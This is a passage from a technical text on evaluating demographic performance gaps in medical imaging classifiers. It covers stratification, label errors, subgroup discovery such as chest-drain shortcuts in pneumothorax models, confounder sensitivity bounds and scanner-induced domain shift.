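Kim and colleagues mathematically removed information about race from the features of six encoders. These features had distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing the information reduced the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. The gap between race groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070.

Kim and colleagues' method subtracts the same set of numbers from the features of every patient in a racial group. With a fixed linear classifier, this changes every score in that group by the same amount, so the AUC within the group cannot change. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier, which allows a small change, but the AUC gap was still likely to stay about the same. A better test of whether race information causes the false alarms would compare false positive rates before and after removing that information.

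### What stratification rules out

Let h be the hospital, v the view and b the age band, and let u be an unmeasured factor such as the severity of disease. Among patients without a given finding, the false positive rate of racial group g within one stratum is

FPR(g; h,v,b) = Σᵤ P(u | g,h,v,b) f(g,u,h,v,b)

where f is the false positive rate among patients with those exact characteristics. A comparison within the stratum holds h, v and b fixed. A gap there cannot come from one group having more Boston patients, more bedside X-rays or more people in an older band. It can still come from differences in u, or from differences in f between racial groups.

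An evaluation has to stratify by all the relevant variables at once. In the first version of Lotfinia and colleagues' paper, the AUC gap between race groups within each X-ray view was still larger than chance would explain. But the images for each view came from several hospitals, so differences between hospitals could have caused the gap.

Stratifying by more variables leaves fewer patients in each stratum. Dividing the 552 Hispanic or Latino patients by two X-ray views and four age bands would leave an average of 69 per stratum, and only some of them would have any given disease.

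Patients in the same stratum can also differ in ways the recorded categories don't capture. The study's age bands are wide, so White patients between 60 and 80, for example, could be several years older on average than Black patients in the same band. The AP category can include both a person in intensive care and someone who was unable to stand for a few minutes.

Severity and the reason for the scan can vary within every stratum, as they could in Glocker and colleagues' balanced test sets. Heart failure, for example, can look like pneumonia on an X-ray. If doctors ordered more scans for suspected heart failure in one racial group, that group could have more false alarms for pneumonia even if the model always gave the same output for identical images.

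### Label errors and false positives

Label errors can make correct predictions look like false alarms. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups. The labels are correct in one group, but in the other, 20 of every 100 images labelled as free of the disease show it. The model flags 16 of those 20 images and 16 of the other 80, so its apparent false positive rate is 32%. That is 12 points higher than in the correctly labelled group, a gap as large as the median gap in the hospital with the larger differences.

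Errors on this scale would also lower the second group's apparent AUC from 0.88 to about 0.80, because the mislabelled images are diseased and the model would rank them below other diseased images only about half the time. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant AUC differences within either hospital, which is some evidence that label errors are not the only cause of the larger gaps, at least for findings common enough to measure well. Smaller errors could still explain part of those gaps.

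How the study labeled uncertain findings could also contribute. In the Boston data, its first version counted a finding as absent if the radiologist was uncertain about it, and left out images whose reports did not mention it. If a radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia" and the model flagged pneumonia, this therefore counted as a false positive. If radiologists expressed uncertainty more often about one group, perhaps because more of its members had poor-quality bedside images, the false positive rate for that group would rise. An evaluator could test this by leaving out the uncertain images.

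## A heart-enlargement classifier whose weak groups have no label

Stratification only works with variables that somebody recorded. When the important variable is missing, an evaluator can have an algorithm sort the images into groups that look alike, then check whether the model does badly in any of them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this on a model that looks for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays from Stanford. Some of the groups they found had much lower accuracy than any group defined by a recorded variable, and the recorded data did not fully explain why. (SHIFT, the procedure from the census example, also searches for badly affected subgroups, but only among recorded variables.)

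### Hidden stratification

The idea goes back to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). *Hidden stratification* means that one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, so good average performance can hide poor performance on one of them.

The main example is pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, a difference that can't be seen in the overall AUC of 0.87. The model had apparently learned to treat the tube as a sign of the disease, so it did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

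A radiologist noticed the problem by looking through the model's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether a simple clustering algorithm would have found it. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. But on a set of bone X-rays, the same algorithm barely separated images showing metal hardware from the rest.

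### How subgroup discovery works

Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of a method from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. It has four steps:

1. Record the classifier's prediction for every image, and use a second model to turn each image into a list of features. The second model here was CLIP, which learned to match ordinary pictures with text.
2. Sort the images into a fixed number of clusters, here 15, so that images in a cluster have similar features and similar predictions.
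3. Measure the classifier's performance in each cluster.
4. Compare each cluster's metadata, such as age, sex, other diseases and X-ray view, with those of all the other images.

The second step uses a *mixture model*, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of features with its own typical predictions. For an image with features z and prediction ŷ, the probability of belonging to cluster j is

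P(j | z, ŷ) ∝ P(j) × P(z | j) × P(ŷ | j)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the predictions influence the clusters. The original Domino also uses the true diagnoses, which encourages clusters with a single type of error, such as false positives. Bissoto and colleagues left the diagnoses out so that the method would also work on new patients without a confirmed diagnosis. They fitted the clusters on one set of images, then assigned the test images to them.

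*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering on a neural network's features may miss differences in how the images were taken, because networks learn to ignore many of those differences.

### Results on 22,281 test images

Over the whole test set, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94. The discovered groups differed from each other much more than the groups defined by metadata did:

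| | 17 metadata groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Share with cardiomegaly | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how common cardiomegaly is may explain part of the spread in accuracy. The model misses more than half of the enlarged hearts but rarely flags a normal one, so its accuracy falls as the disease becomes more common. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in every group, accuracy at prevalence π would be

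0.47π + 0.94(1 − π)

This gives 0.90 at a prevalence of 8% and 0.65 at 61%. Prevalence alone could produce a spread of 25 points, about four fifths of the 31 points observed. This calculation doesn't estimate prevalence's actual contribution, because sensitivity and specificity also varied widely. Bissoto and colleagues rightly take that variation as evidence that prevalence cannot be the whole explanation, but the way the algorithm forms the groups also affects sensitivity and specificity.

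### Gaps that the clustering creates

The group with the lowest accuracy, A5, consists almost entirely of images that the model called positive. The model's sensitivity in this group is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.02. Any group of positive calls would have similar values, because the model has correctly flagged every diseased patient in it and wrongly flagged every healthy one. The accuracy in such a group is the share of its images that come from diseased patients.

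Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% examines 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. It makes 240 positive predictions, 160 of them correct, and 760 negative predictions, 720 of them correct. If we group people by the model's prediction, its accuracy is 67% in the positive group and 95% in the negative group. This 28-point gap would exist even if the model worked equally well for every kind of patient.

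A5 does not seem unusually bad for a group of positive calls. The published figures imply that about 15% of all the test images show cardiomegaly and that between 50% and 65% of the model's positive calls are correct, compared with 61% in A5. A5's low AUC of 0.67 is unsurprising, since images with similar scores are hard to rank. No other discovered group had an AUC significantly different from that of the remaining images.

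The next two weakest groups, with accuracies of 0.76 and 0.77, also have unusually many positive calls. Accuracy in the other 12 groups ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than across the metadata groups.

The gap also depends on γ. In the earlier *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), which used the same X-rays, the gap grew as γ increased, and at higher values the groups became less uniform in their known characteristics. The researchers chose γ = 10, just below the point where uniformity fell sharply. Suppose 90% of calls in one cluster are positive and 10% in another. A positive call is then 9 times as likely in the first cluster, but with γ = 10 the algorithm counts this as a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which can outweigh quite large differences in the features.

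The same study found an even more striking group among photographs of skin lesions. It contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the model classified only 5% of them correctly, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. That is useful to know, but the group could be little more than a list of false alarms.

To measure how much of a gap comes from the sorting, an evaluator could divide the images into 15 groups by the model's score alone. If this produced a similar range of accuracies, the image features would have added little. The evaluator could also cluster on the features alone, with γ set to zero, as another comparison.

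### Two unexplained differences

Groups A1 and A13 both consist largely of X-rays taken from the side. Their metadata are similar, but the model's accuracy is 0.91 in A1 and 0.85 in A13. Many patients in groups A4 and A14 have support devices such as tubes, but the model's sensitivity is 0.39 in A4 and 0.15 in A14. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that experts examine such groups for a characteristic that nobody recorded.

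The sensitivity gap is the weaker evidence. The 95% confidence interval for A4 is 0.39 ± 0.18, which implies that the group contains only about 28 images with cardiomegaly. The model detected about 11 of them. If it had detected 4, the sensitivity would have matched that of A14, so the 24-point difference amounts to about seven images. The confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 to 42 points. This excludes zero, but 15 groups form 105 pairs, so a few differences of this size would likely occur by chance.

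The 6-point difference in accuracy is more than four standard errors if we treat every image as independent. But Weng and colleagues found that CheXpert, the source of these X-rays, has up to 89 images of a single patient, and an algorithm that groups similar images will probably put many of one patient's X-rays together. If these repeated images made the true standard error twice as large, the difference would be only two or three standard errors, which is not very convincing for a pair picked out of 105.

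Even if the difference between A1 and A13 is real, it may not come from an unmeasured factor. A1, unlike A13, contains more healthy patients and more men than the rest of the data. The model also has higher sensitivity in A13 (0.50 against 0.44) and lower specificity (0.91 against 0.97). Clustering on predictions could produce this combination by putting images with higher scores in A13.

The metadata profiles can also miss recorded differences. They include a yes-or-no characteristic only if its effect size, called *Cohen's h*, is at least 0.3 in either direction:

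h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q

Here p is the share of the group that has the characteristic, and q is the share among all other images. Suppose 36% of one group and 64% of another have heart failure, compared with about half of the images outside each group. Each group would have an effect size of about 0.28, so heart failure would appear in neither profile despite a 28-point difference between the two groups. An evaluator should compare the two groups directly on every recorded variable before looking for an unrecorded cause.

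Repeating the analysis would help separate stable groups from noise. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the performance gaps were similar but the descriptions of the groups changed. Lung diseases were more common in 4 of the 15 new groups but in none of the original ones. Two of the weakest groups reappeared, one made up of positive calls and one in which pacemakers were common. An unexplained difference would be more believable if it also reappeared with other features and in new patients.

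### Chest drains and the gap between women and men

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used subgroup discovery in *Slicing Through Bias* to explain a performance gap between men and women, groups that were already labelled. Weng and colleagues had found that pneumothorax models performed better in men on the NIH data and better in women on CheXpert.

At the Technical University of Denmark, Olesen and colleagues clustered images with and without pneumothorax separately, using the classifier's features, and ranked the clusters by Brier score. Drains were absent more often than average in the worst clusters with pneumothorax, and present more often than average in the worst clusters without it. In both sexes, the model also gave higher scores to images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

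The drains were unevenly distributed between men and women:

| Images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

This could explain why the gap changes direction. In the NIH data, women with a pneumothorax have fewer drains, so the model would miss more of their cases. In CheXpert, men without a pneumothorax have more drains, which would cause more false alarms.

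A rough calculation gives gaps in the same directions. Suppose that, in pairs of one patient with a pneumothorax and one without, a model ranks the pair correctly 95% of the time when only the patient with the pneumothorax has a drain, 80% when both or neither have one, and 50% when only the other patient has one. With the CheXpert shares, the AUC is 0.82 in men and 0.84 in women. With the NIH shares, and assuming 10% of people without a pneumothorax have drains, it is 0.85 in men and 0.84 in women. These gaps are small, so drains would have to affect the scores more strongly to explain a large gap.

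In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a model on data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had chest drains and 75% of the other cases did not. The model's AUC was 0.995 on test images that showed both drain and disease or neither, but 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images that showed only one of them.

Olesen and colleagues tested their explanation on CheXpert by making drains equally common in both sexes. The AUC differed significantly between women and men before this change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap. The drain shares also match the direction of the gap in both datasets, which makes this conclusion more convincing than the loss of significance alone would.

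But a patient with a drain is usually in hospital, has already had treatment and may be too ill to stand for the X-ray. Balancing drains makes women and men more alike in these respects too, so the experiment cannot show that only the drain affects the model's predictions. Olesen and colleagues also found different mixes of other diseases in the best and worst clusters, but did not investigate them further.

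For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the best and worst clusters differed in how often images showed heart-monitor wires. The researchers labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among images without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of those in the worst cluster and 10% of those in the best. Among images with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. The paper doesn't report how often women and men had wires, so the wires' role in the sex gap remains a hypothesis.

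The drain explanation may not apply to other models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on the NIH data. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and it showed no notable difference between the sexes.

### Testing a suspected variable

A discovered group is a hypothesis about where a model fails, and people often describe such groups wrongly. In Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues' *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 participants looked at groups of everyday photographs and described the kind of image a model did badly on. The researchers then collected other images matching each description. For groups found by Domino, accuracy on these images was at least 20 points below average in 73% of testable cases. The figure was 49% for a second algorithm and 35% for random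 collections of errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. One reason may be that the algorithms select the errors from a larger category in which the model does fairly well.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) deliberately trained pneumothorax models to fail on images with support devices. Of the ten images that best represented a group found by the framework, 57% on average belonged to this weak group, compared with 47% of all misclassified images. Even this modest improvement is somewhat optimistic, because they reported whichever of the five groups found best matched the weak group.

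An evaluator can test a suspected variable by annotating it in a random sample of images that were not used for the clustering. The annotators should not know the model's predictions or which cluster an image belongs to. If pacemakers explain a weak group, they should be more common in that group, and the model should also do worse on pacemaker images outside the group. The performance gap between the group and the other images should shrink when the evaluator compares images with the same pacemaker status.

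For a gap between women and men, the annotated variable replaces u in the decomposition at the start, and the composition effect is the part of the gap due to women and men having the device at different rates.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 60% and 40%, an evaluator needs about 95 diseased patients with a pacemaker and 95 without. Bissoto and colleagues had pacemaker annotations for only 200 test images. They retrained their classifier to do better on the group in which pacemakers were common, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, this increase could be due to chance.

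Annotators need not be doctors. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) had two data science students look for drains independently, discuss their disagreements and discard any image they could not agree on. This makes the labels more reliable but may remove the hardest images. Automatic labels can be less reliable. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images from the NIH data and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

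Such errors make a variable appear less important than it is. Suppose half the diseased patients have a device, and a model's sensitivity is 80% with it and 60% without. If the annotations are wrong for one in five patients in each group, the measured sensitivities will be 76% and 64%, and the device's apparent effect will be 12 points instead of 20. Balancing the sexes on these annotations would leave part of the device's effect in place, which an evaluator could mistake for an effect of sex.

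## Bounding an unrecorded factor and holding the patients fixed

An evaluator who does not know which variable is missing can still calculate how strong it would have to be to produce a given performance gap. This calculation can rule out factors too weak to explain the gap, but it cannot show that a strong enough factor exists. For some shifted features, such as the scanner, a better option is to test the same patients' tissue under both conditions, so that the patients cannot differ.

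### How strong the factor must be

Suppose an unmeasured factor is either present or absent, and it changes the false positive rate by the same amount in both groups. The composition effect is then a simple product:

composition effect = effect of the factor on the false positive rate × difference in its frequency between the groups

At one of the two hospitals in the chest X-ray comparison, the median gap between race groups was 12 false positives per 100. A factor that raises the false positive rate by 40 percentage points could produce that gap if it were 30 percentage points more common in the group with more false positives, because 0.40 × 30 = 12.

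| The factor raises the false positive rate by | Difference in frequency needed for a 12-point gap |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 12 points |
| 60 points | 20 points |
| 40 points | 30 points |
| 20 points | 60 points |
| 12 points | 100 points |

No factor can raise a rate by more than 100 points, so one whose frequency differs between the groups by less than 12 points cannot produce the whole 12-point gap. A factor that raises the rate by less than 12 points cannot produce it either, even if everyone in one group has the factor and nobody in the other does. Several weaker factors together still could. Three unrelated factors that each raise the rate by 10 points and differ in frequency by 40 points would contribute 4 points each, which adds up to the whole gap.

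Suppose the rates are 18% and 30%. To explain the whole gap, the factor must also be at least 30/18 = 1.67 times as common in the second group as in the first, however large its effect. For example, if the rate is 10% without the factor and 50% with it, the factor explains the gap when 20% of the first group and 50% of the second have it, which makes it 2.5 times as common in the second group.

This version of the argument comes from the dispute over smoking. Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. As Jin, Ren and Zhou recount in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022), Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that such a trait would have to be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers, which was hard to believe. The ratio is most useful when false alarms are rare. With false-alarm rates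 of 1% and 9%, the factor's frequency needs to differ by only 8 points between the groups, but the factor must also be nine times as common in one group as in the other.

The simple product assumes that the factor works in the same way in both groups. Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, give a fuller formula. For groups a and b, let p be the frequency of the factor, e its average effect, and c the covariance between having the factor and the size of its effect on that person. Then

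gap = baseline gap + e_b(p_a − p_b) + p_a(e_a − e_b) + (c_a − c_b)

The baseline gap is the gap if nobody had the factor, and the second term is the simple product. Because of the third term, a factor can affect the gap even if it is equally common in both groups. If half of each group has bedside X-rays, and these raise the false positive rate by 40 points in one group and 16 in the other, they produce a 12-point gap.

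The last term is less obvious. Suppose a bedside X-ray raises the false positive rate by 48 points in patients with heart failure and has no effect in anyone else. In each of two groups, half the patients have heart failure and half get bedside X-rays. In the first group, only the patients with heart failure get bedside X-rays, which adds 24 points to the group's rate. In the second, doctors choose the view without regard to heart failure, so a quarter of patients have both, which adds 12 points. The 12-point gap arises even though heart failure and bedside X-rays are equally common in the two groups.

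An evaluator can allow for such combinations by treating all the unrecorded variables as one factor with many values. The composition effect is then at most the largest difference in the false positive rate between any two values, multiplied by the share of one group that would have to change value to match the other. To explain a 12-point gap, that share must still be at least 12%, but the mismatch may be in a combination of variables that comparing the groups on any single variable would not reveal.

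A candidate confounder should also fit the model's other results. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, race groups with a lower false positive rate also had a lower sensitivity in most models. An illness that looks like pneumonia could explain extra false positives in a group, but not why the model also detects more of that group's real cases.

### Comparing the factor with a recorded variable

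It is hard to judge whether a 30-point difference in an unknown factor is plausible, but a recorded variable can serve as a benchmark. Suppose bedside X-rays raise the false positive rate by 20 points in both groups and make up 65% of the images in one group and 50% in the other. The X-ray view then accounts for 3 of the 12 points. An unmeasured factor would have to contribute three times as much to account for the other 9. If the view is the strongest of many recorded variables and clinicians cannot think of anything three times as important, a feature effect becomes more likely.

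A factor's effect and its imbalance need separate benchmarks, because a factor with a large effect contributes nothing to the gap if it is equally common in both groups. An unmeasured factor with the same 20-point effect as the view would have to differ in frequency by 45 points between the groups to explain the remaining gap, which is three times the imbalance in the view.

The comparison is misleading if the recorded variables are weak because of how they were chosen. Hospitals record what they need for treatment, billing and running the equipment, and this may not include the most important influence on a model's errors. Chest drains, for example, were not labelled in the pneumothorax data, yet they made a large difference to the model's AUC.

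A benchmark can also contain part of the factor the evaluator is worried about. If the sickest patients have bedside X-rays, some of the 20 points attributed to the view are due to severity. Comparing patients with the same view removes that part, so only differences in severity within each view can explain the remaining gap. A severity measure that looked as strong as the view in the full data might contribute much less once the view is held fixed.

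Some recorded variables make poor benchmarks because they nearly reveal which group a person belongs to. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, discuss the general problem of controlling for the wrong variable, using the example of an employer who required a high-school diploma that had little to do with the job. Controlling for diplomas would shrink the measured racial gap in hiring and hide the harm the requirement did. In a hospital, a record of whether the patient needs an interpreter may almost reveal their ethnic group. If an evaluator used it as a benchmark, a factor "as strong as the interpreter record" could overturn nearly any result.

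### Omitted-variable bounds

Regression provides a more general version of the strength calculation. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) explains a widely used method by Cinelli and Hazlett that works for factors with any number of values. The method was designed for the effect of a treatment on an outcome, but an evaluator can adapt it to a performance gap by replacing the treatment with group membership and the outcome with the model's result for each patient. For false positives, the analysis includes only patients without the disease, and the result is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise.

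An omitted factor then changes the estimated gap by

√[R²_Y × R²_S / (1 − R²_S)] × sd_Y / sd_S

R²_S is the share of the variation in group membership that the factor explains after accounting for the recorded variables. R²_Y is the share of the variation in results that the factor explains after accounting for the recorded variables and the group. The two standard deviations measure the variation left to explain in each case.

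The formula can be checked against the example of the factor that was present in 20% of one group and 50% of the other. With groups of equal size and no recorded variables, this factor explains 9.9% of the variation in group membership and 18.3% of the remaining variation in false alarms. Using these values and standard deviations of 0.42 for the results and 0.50 for group membership, the formula gives 12 points, as before.

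The *robustness value* summarises the calculation in one number. It is the share that a factor would have to explain of both group membership and the results, if the two shares were equal, to reduce the gap to zero:

robustness value = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f² = R² / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in results that group membership explains. For false positive rates of 18% and 30%, R² is about 2% and the robustness value is about 13%. That is a large share for individual yes-or-no results, which are so noisy that even important variables explain little of their variation. The X-ray view in the benchmark example would explain only 2% of group membership and 5% of the results.

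Strezhnev shows that the usual calculation is wrong when everyone in a cluster has the same value of the feature. Suppose an evaluator compares two types of scanner across 60 hospitals that each use only one type. An unmeasured confounder must then differ between hospitals, either in policy or in their average patient. It cannot explain why the model is right about one patient and wrong about the next in the same hospital, but an analysis of individual patients still includes that variation.

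In Strezhnev's example, the feature was a county's exposure to rising sea levels, and the outcome was residents' support for climate policy. Only about a third of the remaining variation in support was between counties. Correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%, so the published analysis had made the result look more fragile than it was.

The same problem affects benchmarks. Patients' ages vary both within and between hospitals, but only the variation between hospitals can confound a comparison of scanners. Strezhnev recommends adding each cluster's average to the regression, in this case the average age at each hospital. The correction needs many hospitals. If there are only two, every other difference between them coincides with the difference in scanners, so no regression can separate the scanner's effect from the rest.

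### The marginal sensitivity model

Another approach limits how much the unmeasured factor can reveal about which group a patient belongs to. In the *marginal sensitivity model*, as Jin, Ren and Zhou define it, x stands for the recorded variables, u for the unmeasured factor and T for the treatment. The model compares the odds of treatment with and without knowledge of u:

OR(x,u) = odds(T = 1 | x) / odds(T = 1 | x,u)

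One way to bound an unrecorded factor is to assume that knowing it would multiply a patient's odds of treatment, given the records, by between 1/Γ and Γ. If Γ is 1, knowing the factor doesn't change the odds. If Γ is 2, knowing it can at most double or halve them.

For a performance gap, the evaluator again replaces treatment with group membership. The model then limits how far the groups' mixes can differ among patients with the same records. To find the worst case, the evaluator reweights the patients in the first group, using weights that lie between 1/Γ and Γ and average 1.

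If no variables are recorded and the first group's false positive rate is 18%, reweighting can raise that rate to at most 18% × Γ, as long as Γ is not too large. A Γ of 1.67 is enough to reach the second group's 30%. This is Cornfield's ratio again, and it describes a factor that coincides perfectly with the false alarms. The factor with frequencies of 20% and 50% is less closely tied to them, so it requires a Γ of 2.5 to produce the same gap. At that value, the first group's reweighted rate could be anywhere from 7% to 45%, so an evaluator who considered such a factor plausible could not be sure which group the model serves better.

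The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because Γ depends on the most extreme patients. Suppose a condition affects 2% of one group and 0.1% of the other. This 20-fold difference requires a Γ of 20, but the condition could change the false positive rate by at most 1.9 percentage points. No finite Γ is large enough for a factor that follows a bell curve and steadily raises the log-odds of belonging to one group. Jin, Ren and Zhou therefore propose limiting the average departure from 1 instead of the largest departure.

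### Sensitivity analysis for group gaps

In *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2022) use the difference in heart health between Black women and White men in the United States as their example of a gap between social groups. They ask how much of it would disappear if Black women had the same distribution of education as White men of similar age and genetic risk. Education is the mediator, and they do not estimate an effect of race or gender.

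In a simple linear model, the reduction is the difference in education between the groups multiplied by the effect of education on health. The estimate is wrong if something unrecorded, such as discrimination, affects both education and health. Park and colleagues derive formulas for the resulting error that apply whether the unrecorded factor arises before or after group membership. They also adapt the robustness value to this setting.

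The method extends easily to measures that average individual results, such as the false positive rate, but the AUC would need different formulas. In the benchmark example, giving both groups the same share of bedside X-rays would appear to remove 3 of the 12 points. If severity accounted for half of the view's apparent 20-point effect, changing the view alone would remove only 1.5 points.

Jung and colleagues also started from gaps between groups, but in decisions. Using data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, they compared how often officers searched people of different races who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. They adapted a method by Rosenbaum and Rubin to test how much an unmeasured confounder could change the result, and found that the higher search rates for Black and Hispanic people appeared to hold up even under substantial confounding.

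Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, address a predictor's performance directly, but for a different problem. As with the blood tests, an earlier decision determines whose outcome is known. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them. The evaluator states how far the outcome rate among people with unknown outcomes could differ from the rate among similar people with known outcomes. The method then gives a range for the model's error, sensitivity or false positive rate.

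The earlier troponin example shows how the bounds depend on the evaluator's assumption. Doctors tested 60% of the patients with a given record, and 47.5% of those tested had raised troponin. If an evaluator assumes that the rate among untested patients is between 0 and 35 points lower, the overall rate is between 33.5% and 47.5%, which includes the true value of 35%. If the evaluator allows a difference of only 20 points, the range is 39.5% to 47.5%, which excludes the true value.

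Rambachan and colleagues suggest ways to justify the limits. One is to use a related outcome known for everyone, such as the patient's later health. Another is to use differences in how many tests doctors order, if patients are assigned to doctors more or less at random.

They also calculate a *breakdown* level, the amount of confounding at which a difference between groups disappears. When they ignored confounding, a credit score at a large Australian bank appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how much confounding would remove that difference. In the troponin example, a model that predicts 35% for everyone would seem 12.5 points too low in this group. It would seem perfectly calibrated in another group where doctors tested everybody and 35% had raised troponin. The difference would vanish if the rate among the untested patients were 31 points lower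 than among the tested ones, which is the true gap.

| Method | Built for | What an evaluator must change for a performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted-variable bounds | Effects of a treatment | Use the group as the treatment and the model's result as the outcome |
| Marginal sensitivity model | Effects of a treatment | Use the group as the treatment |
| Park and colleagues | Group gaps in health and other outcomes | Use the model's result as the outcome |
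| Jung and colleagues | Group gaps in decisions | Use the model's result as the decision, and choose what to hold fixed |
| Rambachan and colleagues | A predictor's performance when some outcomes are missing | Nothing for missing outcomes, but it does not deal with differences in patient mix |

### Whether recorded differences predict unrecorded ones

All these methods require the evaluator to choose a plausible strength for the missing factor. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for a way to estimate this strength from the recorded variables. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses. The recorded variables included age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

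Adjusting for those variables did not explain why results differed between sites. The 95% prediction intervals based on the adjustment contained the new site's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals calculated without accounting for the differences.

The recorded differences were more useful as a guide to the size of what remained. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler measured two things for each pair of sites:

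```
Recorded shift:   the average difference in the recorded variables,
                  each in standard deviations
                  (square root of the mean squared difference)

Remaining shift:  the difference in results left after adjustment,
                  divided by the standard deviation of the
                  individual results after adjustment
```

The remaining shift was usually smaller than the recorded one. Prediction intervals based on this rule reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. The pattern appeared only when both shifts were measured in standard deviations.

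Suppose the false positive rate is 18% at the original hospital, so individual results have a standard deviation of about 0.38. If the new hospital's patients differ by an average of 0.2 standard deviations in the recorded variables, then under the rule the remaining difference could be up to 0.2 × 0.38, or about 8 percentage points. A 12-point difference would be surprising unless the patients differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

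The paper explains the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences change the population in no particular direction. This assumption is reasonable for laboratories all trying to run the same experiment. The paper warns that the model may fail when the method of recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Hospitals often differ in this way, because one may receive the region's most difficult cases and another may treat people without insurance. The differences between women and men are not random either.

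The rule also does not separate the two parts of the remaining shift, unmeasured composition and any feature effect. An evaluator with outcomes from both groups can already measure the total and needs to know how to divide it. The rule could be more useful for forecasting how a model will perform at a hospital that has no outcomes yet.

### Five pathology hospitals

Zhang and colleagues, who attributed part of a mortality model's decline to age, also analysed Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour tissue. They trained a model at each hospital, tested it at the other four, and used the same Shapley method to divide the lost accuracy between two factors: the distribution of the images and the relationship between an image and its label. They attributed most of the loss to the distribution.

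This makes it less likely that pathologists at different hospitals label the same image differently, but it gives little information about why the images differ. Hospitals can differ in how they slice, mount, stain and scan tissue, as well as in their patients' tumours. Since the analysis treats the whole image as one variable, it counts all these differences as a change in the distribution of the images. A hospital could get the same result if its scanner produced darker images or if its patients had smaller tumours. Colour correction might help with the darker images but not with the smaller tumours.

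The reweighting is also doubtful, because the images from two hospitals may hardly overlap. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks learned to recognise where a pathology image came from.

### The same slides on several scanners

Unlike a patient, a glass slide can go through several scanners in one afternoon. Using the same slides on each scanner makes P(u|1) equal to P(u|0) in the original decomposition for every characteristic of the patient, the tumour and the stain, recorded or not. The composition effect is therefore zero by design, and any systematic difference in the model's results comes from the scanning.

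Comparisons that don't hold the patients fixed are harder to interpret. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested models that find dividing cells in 200 breast tumours. The average F1 score was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images all came from one other scanner. Aubreville attributes the drop purely to the scanner. But Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, point out that this dataset does not contain the same tissue on different scanners, so the tumours could differ as well.

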